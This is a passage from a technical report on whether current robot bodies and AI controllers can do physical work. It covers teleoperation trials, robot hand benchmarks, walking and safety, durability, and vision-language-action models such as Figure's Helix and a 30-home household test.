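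NimbRo built its robot largely from commercial parts, including two Franka Panda arms, the model that Berman and colleagues later connected to Claude. The robot also had two five-fingered hands and a wheeled base. The judge wore a headset and mechanical gloves that resisted when the robot's fingers touched something. So in 2022, commercially available arms and hands could already operate a drill and find a stone by touch when a person controlled them through an elaborate interface.

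The final also had problems that better control wouldn't fix. In 32% of the runs, the robot took a long time to start moving. Network trouble was the largest cause of failure. Cables also came loose, and software froze. Legged robots had difficulty keeping their balance, which gave wheeled robots a clear advantage.

Touch was a weak point as well. In the semifinals, judges gave the 20 best teams 54% of the available points for touch and force feedback, the lowest score of any item they rated. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023), from the team that finished third, reports that completion rates in the final fell most on tasks that needed dexterous handling and a sense of touch. It is hard to tell from completion rates whether the robots' hands or the operators' gloves were responsible.

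### What delay does to an operator

The judges sat in the same building as the robots, so distance added almost nothing to the delay. The delay is longer for a remote worker in another country. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot under six levels of delay. As the delay grew, they slowed down to keep control. The first statistically significant drop in speed came between 200 and 300 milliseconds of delay, and performance kept getting worse beyond that point.

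Distance alone rarely causes that much delay. A signal in glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the 3,000 kilometres from Manila to Tokyo take about 15 milliseconds each way. Reaching the opposite side of the Earth would take 100 milliseconds each way, which just reaches the range where the drivers began to slow down. Most of the delay that engineers can remove comes from cameras, video compression and network equipment.

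The operator of a fixed arm or a parked excavator can wait for delayed video to catch up. However, a mining truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels three metres during a 300-millisecond delay, so its driver sees the view from three metres back.

With longer delays, operators make a movement and then wait to see the result before making the next, as Black's subjects did at 3.5 seconds. Each wait adds one full delay. If the eye-surgery task, with its 58 movements, needed a wait after each one, a delay of a quarter of a second would add about 15 seconds, and one of 3.5 seconds would add more than three minutes. The operator can reduce the waiting time by giving fewer, larger commands, if a program at the robot's end can carry them out.

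Sharing control in this way may also help people who can give only a few simple commands. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people paralysed in all four limbs used electrical signals from their muscles to operate a robot arm on a wheeled base at home. When a program did part of the work, such as lining the robot up with its target, mean times fell on two of three tasks. The mean time rose on the third, where the user had practised with the automatic alignment only once. The researchers say they need more trials before claiming a benefit.

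### Remote workers in shops and homes

The Japanese company Telexistence began with remote control and later automated most of the work. In 2020, it was testing the Model-T, a robot that workers steered with virtual-reality equipment, at the convenience-store chain FamilyMart. SoraNews24 (2020) reported a plan to have these robots in up to 20 shops by 2022. The later rollout to 300 shops used a different machine, an arm that restocks drinks in refrigerators. The South China Morning Post described the arm as largely autonomous, with remote piloting as a fallback.

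About 60 employees in Manila now monitor robots in more than 300 Japanese shops, according to a Rest of World report quoted by Human Progress. When a robot drops a can, an employee puts on a headset and uses joysticks to recover it. NVIDIA, which makes the processors the system uses, says the robot restocks drinks without help more than 98% of the time. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* says people step in about 4% of the time. The two figures may count different things. At a busy shop that restocks 1,000 drinks a day, NVIDIA's figure would mean fewer than 20 rescues a day, and Slashdot's about 40.

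Each successful rescue is a clear teleoperation test, because a person succeeds with the same arm, in the same shop and with the same fallen can, just after the robot's own program has failed. The robot lacked adequate control in these cases. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot controllers, also has operators take over when a robot makes a mistake, and the controller learns from their corrections. Counting the failed rescues would show how often the arm itself is the obstacle.

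The shops also provide years of daily use, which laboratory trials can't. But the work is narrow, with standard bottles and cans in a fixed place. The Robot Report said in 2022 that each robot replaced one to three hours of human labour a day.

Slow remote work can still be economical if wages are low enough. The workers in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot, or about $1.60 to $2 an hour for a 160-hour month. In the bin-picking test, work by remote control took four times as long as work by hand. At that speed, an operator controlling a robot all the time would do the equivalent of one hour of manual work for roughly $6 to $8 in wages, before the cost of the robot. An earlier advertisement covered by SoraNews24 offered pilots of shop robots in Japan 1,450 yen an hour, and at that rate the same work would cost 5,800 yen.

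Homes are much less orderly than shop refrigerators. The American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for housework, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, a person with a headset controlled it throughout, and Fortune (2025) confirms that NEO did none of the tasks by itself. It took 1 minute 7 seconds to bring a bottle of water from the refrigerator, and the door was the main difficulty, according to Notebookcheck. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes, according to DroneXL (2025). Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her saying that NEO needed two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher.

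The trial shows that NEO's body can do these chores, so a good enough program could do them with the same body. The trial gives little reason to expect that the chores would be done well. At 100 seconds per item, loading 30 items into a dishwasher would take 50 minutes. The headset and controllers probably cause part of that slowness, but one reporter's visit to an early model isn't enough to work out how much.

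1X includes remote human operation with its robot NEO. For the first owners, NEO can do only basic jobs alone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For anything harder, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in the United States sees through NEO's cameras and guides it through the work. Owners can also steer it themselves, from anywhere, with a phone app and a headset. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO's autonomy is limited in practice to tasks of about 30 seconds, such as opening a door.

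The sessions also produce training data from real homes, which 1X needs to make NEO more autonomous. The company is selling the robot before its program can do most of the chores, betting that the body is already good enough and that control will catch up. Vargas (2026) similarly writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands can now sense touch and regulate their force, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

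## Are today's robot hands, arms and legs good enough?

Few robot arms have anything like a human hand. Most end in a parallel gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart, or in a set of suction cups. Engineers developed the parallel gripper in the mid-1960s, and the German company Schunk now sells more than 1,000 varieties, according to Rodney Brooks (2025) in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks is a roboticist formerly at MIT, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter.

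The market for robot hands with several jointed fingers is still small. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) compares more than 40 of these hands. It cites unaudited estimates that 19,200 were sold in China in 2025, with 70,200 forecast for 2026. A job that needs fingers will therefore usually need a new hand, but perhaps not a new arm, because makers of stand-alone hands mostly put the motors in the palm so that the hand fits any arm.

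*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) calls a hand dexterous if it can change an object's position or angle without putting it down. A parallel gripper can hold almost anything but can hardly turn it in its grip. To hold a screwdriver differently, the robot has to lay it on the table or pass it to a second arm, then grip it again. This takes time but is good enough for many jobs.

Most of the robot figures below are makers' claims that Pei collected. The human figures for touch and strength come from Brooks and Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*.

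| Property | Human hand | Two-finger gripper | Multi-finger robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | More than 20 | Usually 1 | 6 (Linkerbot O6, 2025) to 22 (Unitree Dex5-S, 2026) |
| Strength | An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand | Depends on the model | 4 kg load (Shadow, an older design); 30 kg rated load (Linkerbot O30, 2026); 20 newtons at a fingertip (Sharpa Wave, 2025–26) |
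| Touch | About 17,000 receptors, some 1,000 of them at each fingertip | Often none | None (LEAP, 2023); 1,140 sensing cells (PaXini DexH13, 2025); 1,500 (Xiaomi, 2026) |
| Speed | 1,331 items an hour between bins in the PhAIL test | 330 an hour in the same test, under remote control | No comparable test; fingers of the Awiwi research hand reached about 3,500 degrees a second |
| Durability | Heals, and lasts a working life | Decades of factory use as a type | 10,000 cycles in a test (ORCA, 2025); over 300,000 claimed (Wuji Hand, 2025–26) |
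| Price | – | Depends on the model | $930 (Linkerbot O6, 2025); $6,500 (Dex5-S, 2026); $16,000 (Wuji Hand, 2025–26); over $100,000 (Shadow) |

Buyers can't compare many of these numbers directly. Abuelsamen found that makers use "fingertip force" for six different measurements, including the pull needed to straighten a bent finger and the pinch between two fingers. Nine hands have a stated payload, but no two makers tested it the same way. Even the number of degrees of freedom may be a count of all the joints, only the powered ones, or the motors.

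### How much do extra fingers help?

In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of extra joints on a single hand. They mounted ORCA, an open-source hand, on a Franka arm and locked some of its joints to make four versions, from two fingers with five degrees of freedom to five fingers with 16. The same operator controlled every version through motion-capture gloves and normally recorded 20 attempts at each of 18 tasks, which included using scissors, moving chopsticks and removing a plastic screw.

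Each attempt received a score of

0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed,

where correctness runs from 0 to 1 and speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time. Under this formula, a hand that completes a task perfectly but takes four times as long as a person still scores 0.85, so a high score doesn't mean that the robot is fast.

All four versions could grasp all the test objects. Adding a third finger made grasps much steadier, but going from three fingers to five helped little unless the fingers could also move sideways. Some tasks, such as using chopsticks, required sideways movement of the thumb or fingers. Others, including scissors and the screw, went about equally well with every version. No version could reliably keep turning an object that dropped back when the fingers lost hold of it.

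The gloves or the operator may have caused that last failure. Abuelsamen counts 31 papers on learned controllers that turn objects within a robot hand. In one, a controller trained in simulation turned objects in a real four-fingered hand using only 16 on-off touch sensors and no camera. So programs may be able to do some things with these hands that a remote operator can't.

The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had 15–38% higher average success at stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15. It found little further gain beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, and nobody has checked the result independently. Pei also cites a review of 125 papers which concluded that a human-like design doesn't help with turning objects in the hand.

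### What touch adds when a robot plugs in a cable

A robot plugging a network cable into the back of a computer can use a camera to guide the plug to within a millimetre or two of the socket. By then the fingers and the plug block the camera's view, so the robot needs force readings to push the plug in.

The controller must first detect contact. Suppose the arm, fingers and plug together give way by one millimetre for every 20 newtons of force. If the arm is moving at 20 millimetres a second and its controller reacts a tenth of a second late, the arm travels two millimetres too far and presses with 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram object. That force could bend a pin. A slow or distant AI model would therefore need a fast program at the robot to stop the movement when the force reaches a limit. Pei describes recent systems with such a contact controller beneath the main policy.

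The robot then has to align the plug with the socket. If the plug is too far left, it hits the left rim of the socket, which pushes back on that side. The direction of this force and the twist it causes show which way to move the plug. If the plug is tilted, it can touch opposite walls of the socket and wedge, and pushing harder then only increases the friction. A controller that can detect the tilt can straighten the plug before pushing again.

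The plug may also slip between the fingers. Two fingers that each press with force N can resist a push of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If insertion takes 20 newtons and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 20 newtons. The maker of the Sharpa Wave claims its fingers can press that hard. BiDexHand, an open-source design, can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its average peak fingertip force is only 2.14 newtons. When a plug slips, the joint sensors still show the hand moving forward, so a controller without touch sensing may register the plug as inserted.

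Finally, the resistance rises as the latch bends, then drops suddenly when the latch clicks into place. This drop is often better evidence of success than a picture.

A force sensor in the wrist can also detect contact and the twist from a misaligned plug, though it has more trouble than fingertip sensors do telling a slipping plug from one that is going in. Flexible joints can make precise alignment less important. In one test that Pei cites, a gripper with adjustable stiffness was 60% more successful than a rigid gripper at putting a peg in a hole.

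Even so, *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) says that factories still rely heavily on people for connector insertion and cable routing, despite decades of research. Its test boards imitate data-centre cabling, car wiring harnesses and gearbox assembly.

Most research on learned controllers for hands leaves touch out. Of the 113 methods Abuelsamen reviewed, only eight used touch sensors on a real hand while the final controller was running, and almost all of these used simple sensors. One reason is that touch is hard to simulate, and another is that touch sensors wear out. In ORCA's durability test, the silicone skin on two fingertips deteriorated after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires broke on three fingers after about 4,500 to 7,000. A new fingertip could detect a force of 0.05 newtons, while a worn one needed 6.38 newtons.

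### Do robots need better hands or more data?

Brooks argues that humanoids trained mainly on video of people's hands will not become dexterous. When he wrote, Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train their robots this way. Learning from large amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text, but Brooks attributes this partly to how engineers prepare the data. They split sound into frequency bands, arrange pixels in a grid and cut text into parts of words. No such preparation exists for touch, because people have never had a technology for recording, sending and replaying it.

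To show how much touch matters, he describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles after she gets hold of one, and takes four times as long to light it. The videos show only one person, who had no time to adapt, and she still lit the match. They are better evidence that touch helps people work quickly with their hands than that people can't do such tasks without it.

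A reader of the essay made a similar objection, pointing to a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she is far less dexterous than a factory job requires. He added that nobody without touch could pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into.

Some newer results support part of his argument. According to Pei, a project called Liber-0 found that 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves improved a robot more than two million hours of web video did, with the rest of the training unchanged. The gloves may have helped because they recorded finger positions more accurately, not because they recorded touch, but either way the kind of data mattered more than the amount. However, another project, EgoScale, found that its predictions kept improving and its robot completed more of its tasks with more hours of people's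 movements in the training. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that recordings of hands without touch teach a robot little.

Brooks also says that robot hands in impressive videos do one task and don't generalise beyond it. Kedia, Lum and colleagues give a counterexample in *SimToolReal*. They trained a single controller in simulation that could then pick up real tools it had never encountered, from thin markers to thick hammers, turn them in the hand and use them. But this controller learned by trial and error, so its success doesn't show that learning from video is enough.

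Brooks discloses a commercial interest in the question. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over the work soon have asked him why they should fund it. He thinks it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Kevin Lynch of Northwestern University, who belongs to a federally funded group developing robot hands, says the group aims to achieve useful dexterity in ten years, according to OODA Loop's *The hands problem holding back the humanoid revolution*.

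The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also sees a hardware problem. In *Robot Dexterity* (Read, 2024), its programme director Jenny Read calls dexterous manipulation a "critical bottleneck" to the wide use of robots, and says AI will do little for dexterity unless hardware improves by a comparable amount. She argues that a successful teleoperation test doesn't prove a robot's body is suitable, because the human brain is good at making up for bad hardware. She proposes designing the body and the controller together. A soft fingertip that settles around an object, for example, leaves less for the controller to calculate. Animals work with imprecise muscles and delays of 25 to 200 milliseconds, while robots typically rely on delays of about one millisecond, and insects do complex tasks with around a million neurons.

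A good enough AI controller might make up for a poor hand too, so this argument is mostly about the extra computing power and time it would need to do so. Read was making the case for a programme that ARIA was about to fund, and companies also benefit from this view. For example, Shadow Robot, which makes expensive robot hands, advertises workshops supported by ARIA in *Why your industry needs dexterity not humanoids*.

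Junghee Ryu, who founded the robot-software company RLWRLD, takes the opposite position. R&D World reports that he called data the most underrated problem in robotics and hardware the most overrated. His company claims that its controller, RLDX-1, succeeded in 86.8% of manipulation tasks on a humanoid called ALLEX, while controllers from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA reached about 40%. All three controllers ran on the same robot, so its body cannot explain the difference. But RLWRLD ran the comparison itself, on the robot it had used to train RLDX-1. ALLEX also has five-fingered hands, so the result doesn't show that a cheaper hand would be good enough. RLWRLD sells controllers and collects data in its customers' workplaces, so it gains if buyers believe that data is what they lack.

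Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that sells no robots, also considers data the likely constraint. It cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for robot manipulation are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. However, that argument compares data with computing power and doesn't address whether better hands would help more. Inference Magazine argues that even with perfect simulation and the best possible learning method, today's hardware could not do everything people do. It bases this partly on hands that can carry 4 to 9 kilograms and have 17 or 94 touch sensors, but newer products exceed those figures several times over.

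The two sides of this dispute also overlap, because collecting and using data depends partly on hardware. If a controller needs recordings of touch, someone has to build sensors to make them. Pei reports that in the Liber-0 project, robots with more human-like bodies gained more from the same human data.

Much useful work may not require a good hand. According to Brooks, shippers have adopted soft packaging that suction cups can pick up easily. R&D World reports that Amazon's Vulcan system handles about three-quarters of the types of item in the company's warehouses. It also describes a factory run by the Japanese company FANUC where robots have built other robots since 2001, for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. These machines are designed for one job, in surroundings arranged to suit them. Yong-Jae Kim, whose company makes the ALLEX humanoid, said at the same event as Ryu that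 five fingers would sometimes be "overkill". Pei expects two types of hand to remain in use, with 6 to 12 degrees of freedom for fast industrial grasping and 20 to 22 for research and general-purpose humanoids.

### What DexBench counts as dexterity

RLWRLD has proposed a common test called DexBench. In *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (2026), Ryu and two colleagues, Ahn and Cho, say that thousands of tasks they observed in factories, warehouses and services break down into 18 elementary ones. These combine into about 80 test cases, which the company says cover most of the handling work in those industries. DexBench sorts the skills involved into five groups, which the cable can illustrate:

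- Finding a grip that holds on different shapes, such as plugs of several sizes.
- Making contact in exactly the right place, such as bringing the plug to the mouth of the socket.
- Acting at the right moment when something moves or disappears from view, such as catching a cable that swings behind the computer.
- Sensing force, to stop a slip or seat a part that no camera can see.
- Dividing a job into steps and recovering when one fails, such as pulling back a jammed plug and trying again.

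A second scale describes how difficult the object is to perceive and control, from a rigid block to something soft or unpredictable. Ryu and his colleagues say that lifting a box off a shelf needs only one of the five skills, while plugging in a connector or folding clothes needs all five.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, considers folding much easier. In a passage Brooks quotes, Holson says towels and T-shirts need only a pinch grip, a camera and accuracy of one to three centimetres. The household tests by Zhou and colleagues support Holson's view, because operators could fold towels with robot arms, though slowly. Folding jobs also vary widely in difficulty. One of Holson's own proposed tests is to take a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, hang it up and fasten a button.

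Nobody in this dispute doubts that robots can move boxes. The disagreement is clearer over connectors, where Ryu expects progress from more workplace data, Brooks from learning with touch, and Read from new hands designed together with their controllers.

DexBench is not a neutral test of this. RLWRLD's own team designed it to evaluate RLDX-1, according to *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026). The companies that have endorsed the test include CJ Logistics, Mitsui Chemicals and ANA, which have also invested in RLWRLD.

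Success on elementary tasks may not carry over to whole jobs. In BAAI's *Real-world robot benchmark for manipulation policies*, researchers trained policies on 15 elementary tasks per robot, with 100 demonstrations each, and then tested them on combinations they had never practised. Policies that did well on the individual tasks did not always do well on the combinations.

A test may also fail to show whether a task needs more than a two-finger gripper. *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of existing benchmarks for robot hands. If a gripper can do every task in a test, a high score doesn't justify buying a more capable hand.

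### Stairs, ladders and falls

Ryu and his colleagues call locomotion "largely solved", which is much truer of walking across a room than of working all day in a building with stairs, ladders and people.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency, tested movement and handling together. In the June 2015 final, remotely operated robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST, a South Korean institute, won in about 44 minutes with a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels. Many robots that relied on walking fell. Walking has improved greatly since, but wheels still had the advantage in the XPRIZE final of 2022.

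On flat floors, wheels are hard to beat, because they save energy and a robot with a wide enough base doesn't have to balance. Steps are another matter. To push a wheel of radius r over a step of height h from its axle, a robot carrying weight W on that wheel needs a horizontal force of

W·√(2rh − h²)/(r − h).

Pushing a wheel over a step half as high as the wheel's radius takes a force 1.7 times the weight on the wheel, and the force grows without limit as the step's height approaches the radius. A motor in the wheel helps if the tyre grips the edge, but small wheels still can't climb ordinary stairs. A tracked robot can, if its tracks are long enough to rest on at least two step edges at once. It also copes well with loose rubble, but it needs space to turn.

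Legs can step over gaps and use separate footholds, so they suit stairs and uneven ground, provided the controller places each foot well. A ladder is much harder for a humanoid because its hands must bear part of its weight. If a 60-kilogram robot briefly puts half its weight on one hand, that hand must hold 30 kilograms, which is the rated load of the Linkerbot O30 and more than seven times that of the older Shadow hand. Tight spaces are awkward for all these machines because an arm needs room to bend its elbow, even where the base fits.

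Drones can avoid stairs and ladders, but they are poor at physical work. A drone that pushes on a valve pushes itself away from it. The power needed to hover also rises in proportion to weight^1.5, so a drone twice as heavy needs about 2.8 times the power. With the same battery, it would stay in the air for about a third as long.

Brooks's main worry about walking robots near people is falls. The robots' motors correct a stumble by putting a lot of energy into the legs. If the correction fails, the legs can swing freely and hit whatever is nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

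The danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same shape and materials, has eight times the mass, so Brooks estimates that its motors must supply at least eight times the energy. If it falls, it releases 16 times the energy, because it is heavier and also drops twice as far. A small humanoid that is safe at a trade fair is therefore weak evidence that an adult-sized one would be safe.

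A commenter on Brooks's essay who seems to speak for Agility Robotics, maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can keep humanoids in areas separate from people, as they already do with industrial arms. The commenter also called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave such an area, but Brooks was sceptical. Separation makes some factory work possible now, but it doesn't help in a home, where a robot would have to work next to its owner.

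### Payload, batteries and wear

The farther an arm reaches, the less it can lift. Holding five kilograms 20 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 10 newton-metres of torque, while holding it at 80 centimetres takes about 39, not counting the torque needed to hold up the arm itself. A factory arm bolted to the floor can have large motors and a heavy base, but a humanoid has to carry its motors and can tip over when it leans out with a load.

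The load an arm is rated to carry includes the weight of the hand. A Shadow hand with its forearm weighs about 4.3 kilograms, so an arm rated for 5 kilograms would have only about 0.7 kilograms left for the object. The Unitree Dex5-S weighs 620 grams and would leave about 4.4 kilograms.

A fixed arm can run on mains power all day, but a mobile robot has to stop to recharge. A robot that works for two hours and then recharges for two is available half the time. Swapping its battery in five minutes instead would raise that to 96%. Battery life therefore limits work at a remote site, where nobody can change the battery, much more than work in a staffed warehouse.

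Wear may be a bigger problem for hands. Pei thinks the main constraint on robot hands is now durability under realistic loads rather than the number of joints. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. If every object weighed five kilograms and the robot ran 24 hours a day, such a hand would fail within ten minutes.

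Makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, enough for about 30 to 63 days at that pace. Pei warns that these figures can't predict when a hand will need replacing, because makers use different loads and definitions of failure.

At those ratings, the cost of replacement matters as much as the downtime. A $16,000 Wuji Hand that lasted exactly 300,000 grasps would cost about 5 cents per grasp. People in PhAIL moved 1,331 items an hour, which at a wage of $20 an hour would cost about 1.5 cents per item. The maker claims more than 300,000 cycles, so the hand's real cost per grasp may be lower, but for simple picking, replacing a sophisticated hand could still cost more than it saves in wages.

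When Figure tried its humanoids at a BMW factory, the forearm failed more often than any other part, according to the company. There is little independent evidence of how long robots work between failures, except for factory arms, which have been in use for decades. Pei lists long-term reliability among the areas where evidence on robot hands is still limited.

### Sorting the work

In the table below, "can do" means that machines already do the work routinely, and "can do slowly" means that a person has done it through a robot under test conditions. The last group covers work that current robot bodies have not done dependably or safely, even if an occasional attempt succeeds. Connectors and cable routing don't fit well in any group. People still do most of this work, and no test has established whether the limitation is today's robot hands or their controllers.

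| Present hardware | Work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can do | Weld, load machines and assemble parts that arrive in a known position | Five million industrial robots; FANUC's factory, which runs up to 30 days unsupervised, per R&D World |
| Can do | Pick up parcels and most warehouse goods | Common use of suction cups, per Brooks; about three-quarters of item types at Amazon, per R&D World |
| Can do | Carry goods over flat floors | 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, per International Federation of Robotics |
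| Can do slowly | Fold towels, pour water, open boxes and scoop rice | Up to 98.5% success over ten household tasks, but at 3.7 to 9.2 times the time of bare hands, per Zhou and colleagues |
| Can do slowly | Use scissors, remove a plastic screw and grasp objects of many shapes | Teleoperation of a multi-finger hand, per Liconti and colleagues |
| Can do slowly | Use a power drill and pick out a stone by touch | 67% and 60% success among robots that reached those tasks, per Behnke and colleagues |
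| Cannot do dependably | Lift five-kilogram objects all day with some popular multi-finger hands | Failures after about 50 grasps, per Pei |
| Cannot do dependably | Rely on ORCA's fingertip sensors for a full day of warehouse picking | Worn skin and broken wires after 2,000 to 7,000 grasps, per Abuelsamen |
| Cannot do safely | Walk at full adult size right beside people | Energy released in falls, and advice to keep three metres away, per Brooks |

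## How well do controllers trained for robots do physical work?

Figure, Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and Xiaomi have all built vision-language-action models (VLAs), controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text on the internet to describe images and answer questions about them. Its builders then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

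### From pictures to movements

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the sink". The VLA splits the camera image into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. The network combines these lists, so the numbers for "cup" come to depend on the patches that show the cup. The last layers turn the result into a short run of movements, for example the next 50 positions of every joint, spread over one second. The robot carries out all or part of the run and takes new pictures, and the model computes the next run.

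Long runs need fewer computations, which suits a slow model, but the arm moves open-loop until the run ends.

Different people also do the same job differently. If half the demonstrators reach round a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average of their movements will knock the bottle over. One remedy is diffusion, in which the network starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into one plausible movement. NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), generates movements this way.

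According to Figure's *Helix*, large vision-language models can handle many objects and places but are slow, while small movement networks are fast but less general. The VLA it describes, which Figure launched in 2025, combines the two. The large network has seven billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the camera image, the robot's posture and the instruction into one list of numbers. The small network has 80 million weights. It uses that list and the newest camera image to send 200 commands a second to the wrists, fingers, torso and head, which have 35 degrees of freedom in all.

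The small network therefore sends 22 to 29 commands for every update from the large one. A hand moving at half a metre a second travels six or seven centimetres between updates, but only 2.5 millimetres between commands. The small network always works with a slightly outdated summary from the large one, so Figure built the same lag into its training. Both networks run on processors inside the robot. GR00T N1 has a similar division. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network that makes 1,000 updates a second to handle balance and contact.

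Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated work, and another AI model later wrote an instruction to match each clip. Helix also estimates how much of the task it has completed, which tells the robot when to stop. Much depends on the accuracy of this estimate, as the retry formula showed, but Figure did not report it. The company also said its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects, but it gave no success rate.

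### One controller for different bodies

A controller trained on one humanoid is useful for the millions of robot arms already in factories only if its skills carry over to them. Researchers call this transfer between embodiments, meaning that data from one robot body improves the control of another.

Even two robots of the same model differ slightly in their joints and cameras. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes how each robot calibrates itself so that the same weights work on every unit. Using one controller on different robot models is harder because their commands don't match. An arm with seven joints and a gripper takes eight numbers at a time, while Helix sends 35 to the upper body of Figure's robot.

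Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration led by Google DeepMind, pooled over a million recordings from 22 robots. For training, its researchers described every movement, whatever the arm, with seven numbers for the gripper's change in position and angle and how far it should open. Each robot's own software worked out the joint angles.

Training on data pooled from different robots helped, but unevenly. On robots with few recordings, a small model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' existing controllers. On robots with plenty of recordings, it did not beat a controller trained on that robot alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the pooled data. The clearest evidence of transfer came from skills that Google's robot had never practised but another arm, the WidowX, had. The larger model's success rate on these skills was 27% without the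 pooled data, 76% with it, and 43% with the WidowX recordings left out. But these controllers ran only arms with simple grippers, and their commands consisted of seven numbers, too few to control fingers or legs as well.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, controlled a wider range of robots with one set of weights: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. Google reported that when a task was demonstrated on only one of these robots, the others could do it too. In *Being-H0.5*, Luo, Wang and colleagues go further by treating human movement as a common language for all robot bodies. They sort every robot's commands into shared slots so that recordings of one wrist can help control another.

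There are far more recordings of people than of any robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested whether video of people can teach a robot. Adding human video to the training raised the robot's score from 32% to 71% in a test with spices, from 25% to 50% in tidying a dresser, and from 57% to 78% in sorting eggs. Human video helped nearly as much as new recordings from the robot itself for the eggs and the dresser, but much less for clearing a table.

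These gains depended on the controller's earlier training. Without varied robot data, the network represented human and robot images differently, and what it learned from one did not help it with the other. As the researchers added more tasks, places and robot bodies, the representations began to overlap. Physical Intelligence attributes the overlap solely to the greater amount and variety of robot data.

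NVIDIA reports that after training on video of humans and a set of matched human and robot recordings, a robot that had learned to fold towels could learn to fold a shirt from one demonstration. NVIDIA's footage of the robot plays at eight times real speed.

Open X-Embodiment, Google and Physical Intelligence all had recordings from the robots they tested. Their results make it plausible that an unfamiliar arm would need tens of demonstrations instead of thousands, but they don't show that a VLA can control a robot body it hasn't been trained on.

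### Thirty unfamiliar homes

According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Figure tested its newest model, Helix 2.5, on this in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports. Figure 03 humanoids had to put scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed.

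Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance. They appear in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026):

- The robot had to collect all 13 to 15 toys, with at most a minute for each.
- Every towel had to end up with its four corners within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes.
- The pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth, in at most a minute per pillow and per side.

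A partly finished task counted as a failure, as did any run in which a person stepped in for safety. Figure used one fixed set of weights per task across all 30 homes.

Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). With that many trials, chance could shift the rate by about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because trials in the same home resemble one another.

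In Figure's announcement, "zero-shot" means that the homes and objects were new to the robots. Figure had already trained the robots to do all three chores elsewhere, with other toys, towels and bedding, so a fourth chore would presumably need new training data.

To test where the ability came from, Figure also trained a second controller with the same design and the same recordings of the three chores, but without first training it on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour. This controller succeeded in 9% of trials (Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, gives 8.3%). The difference is far too large to be chance, and because everything else stayed the same, it must come from the training on Index.

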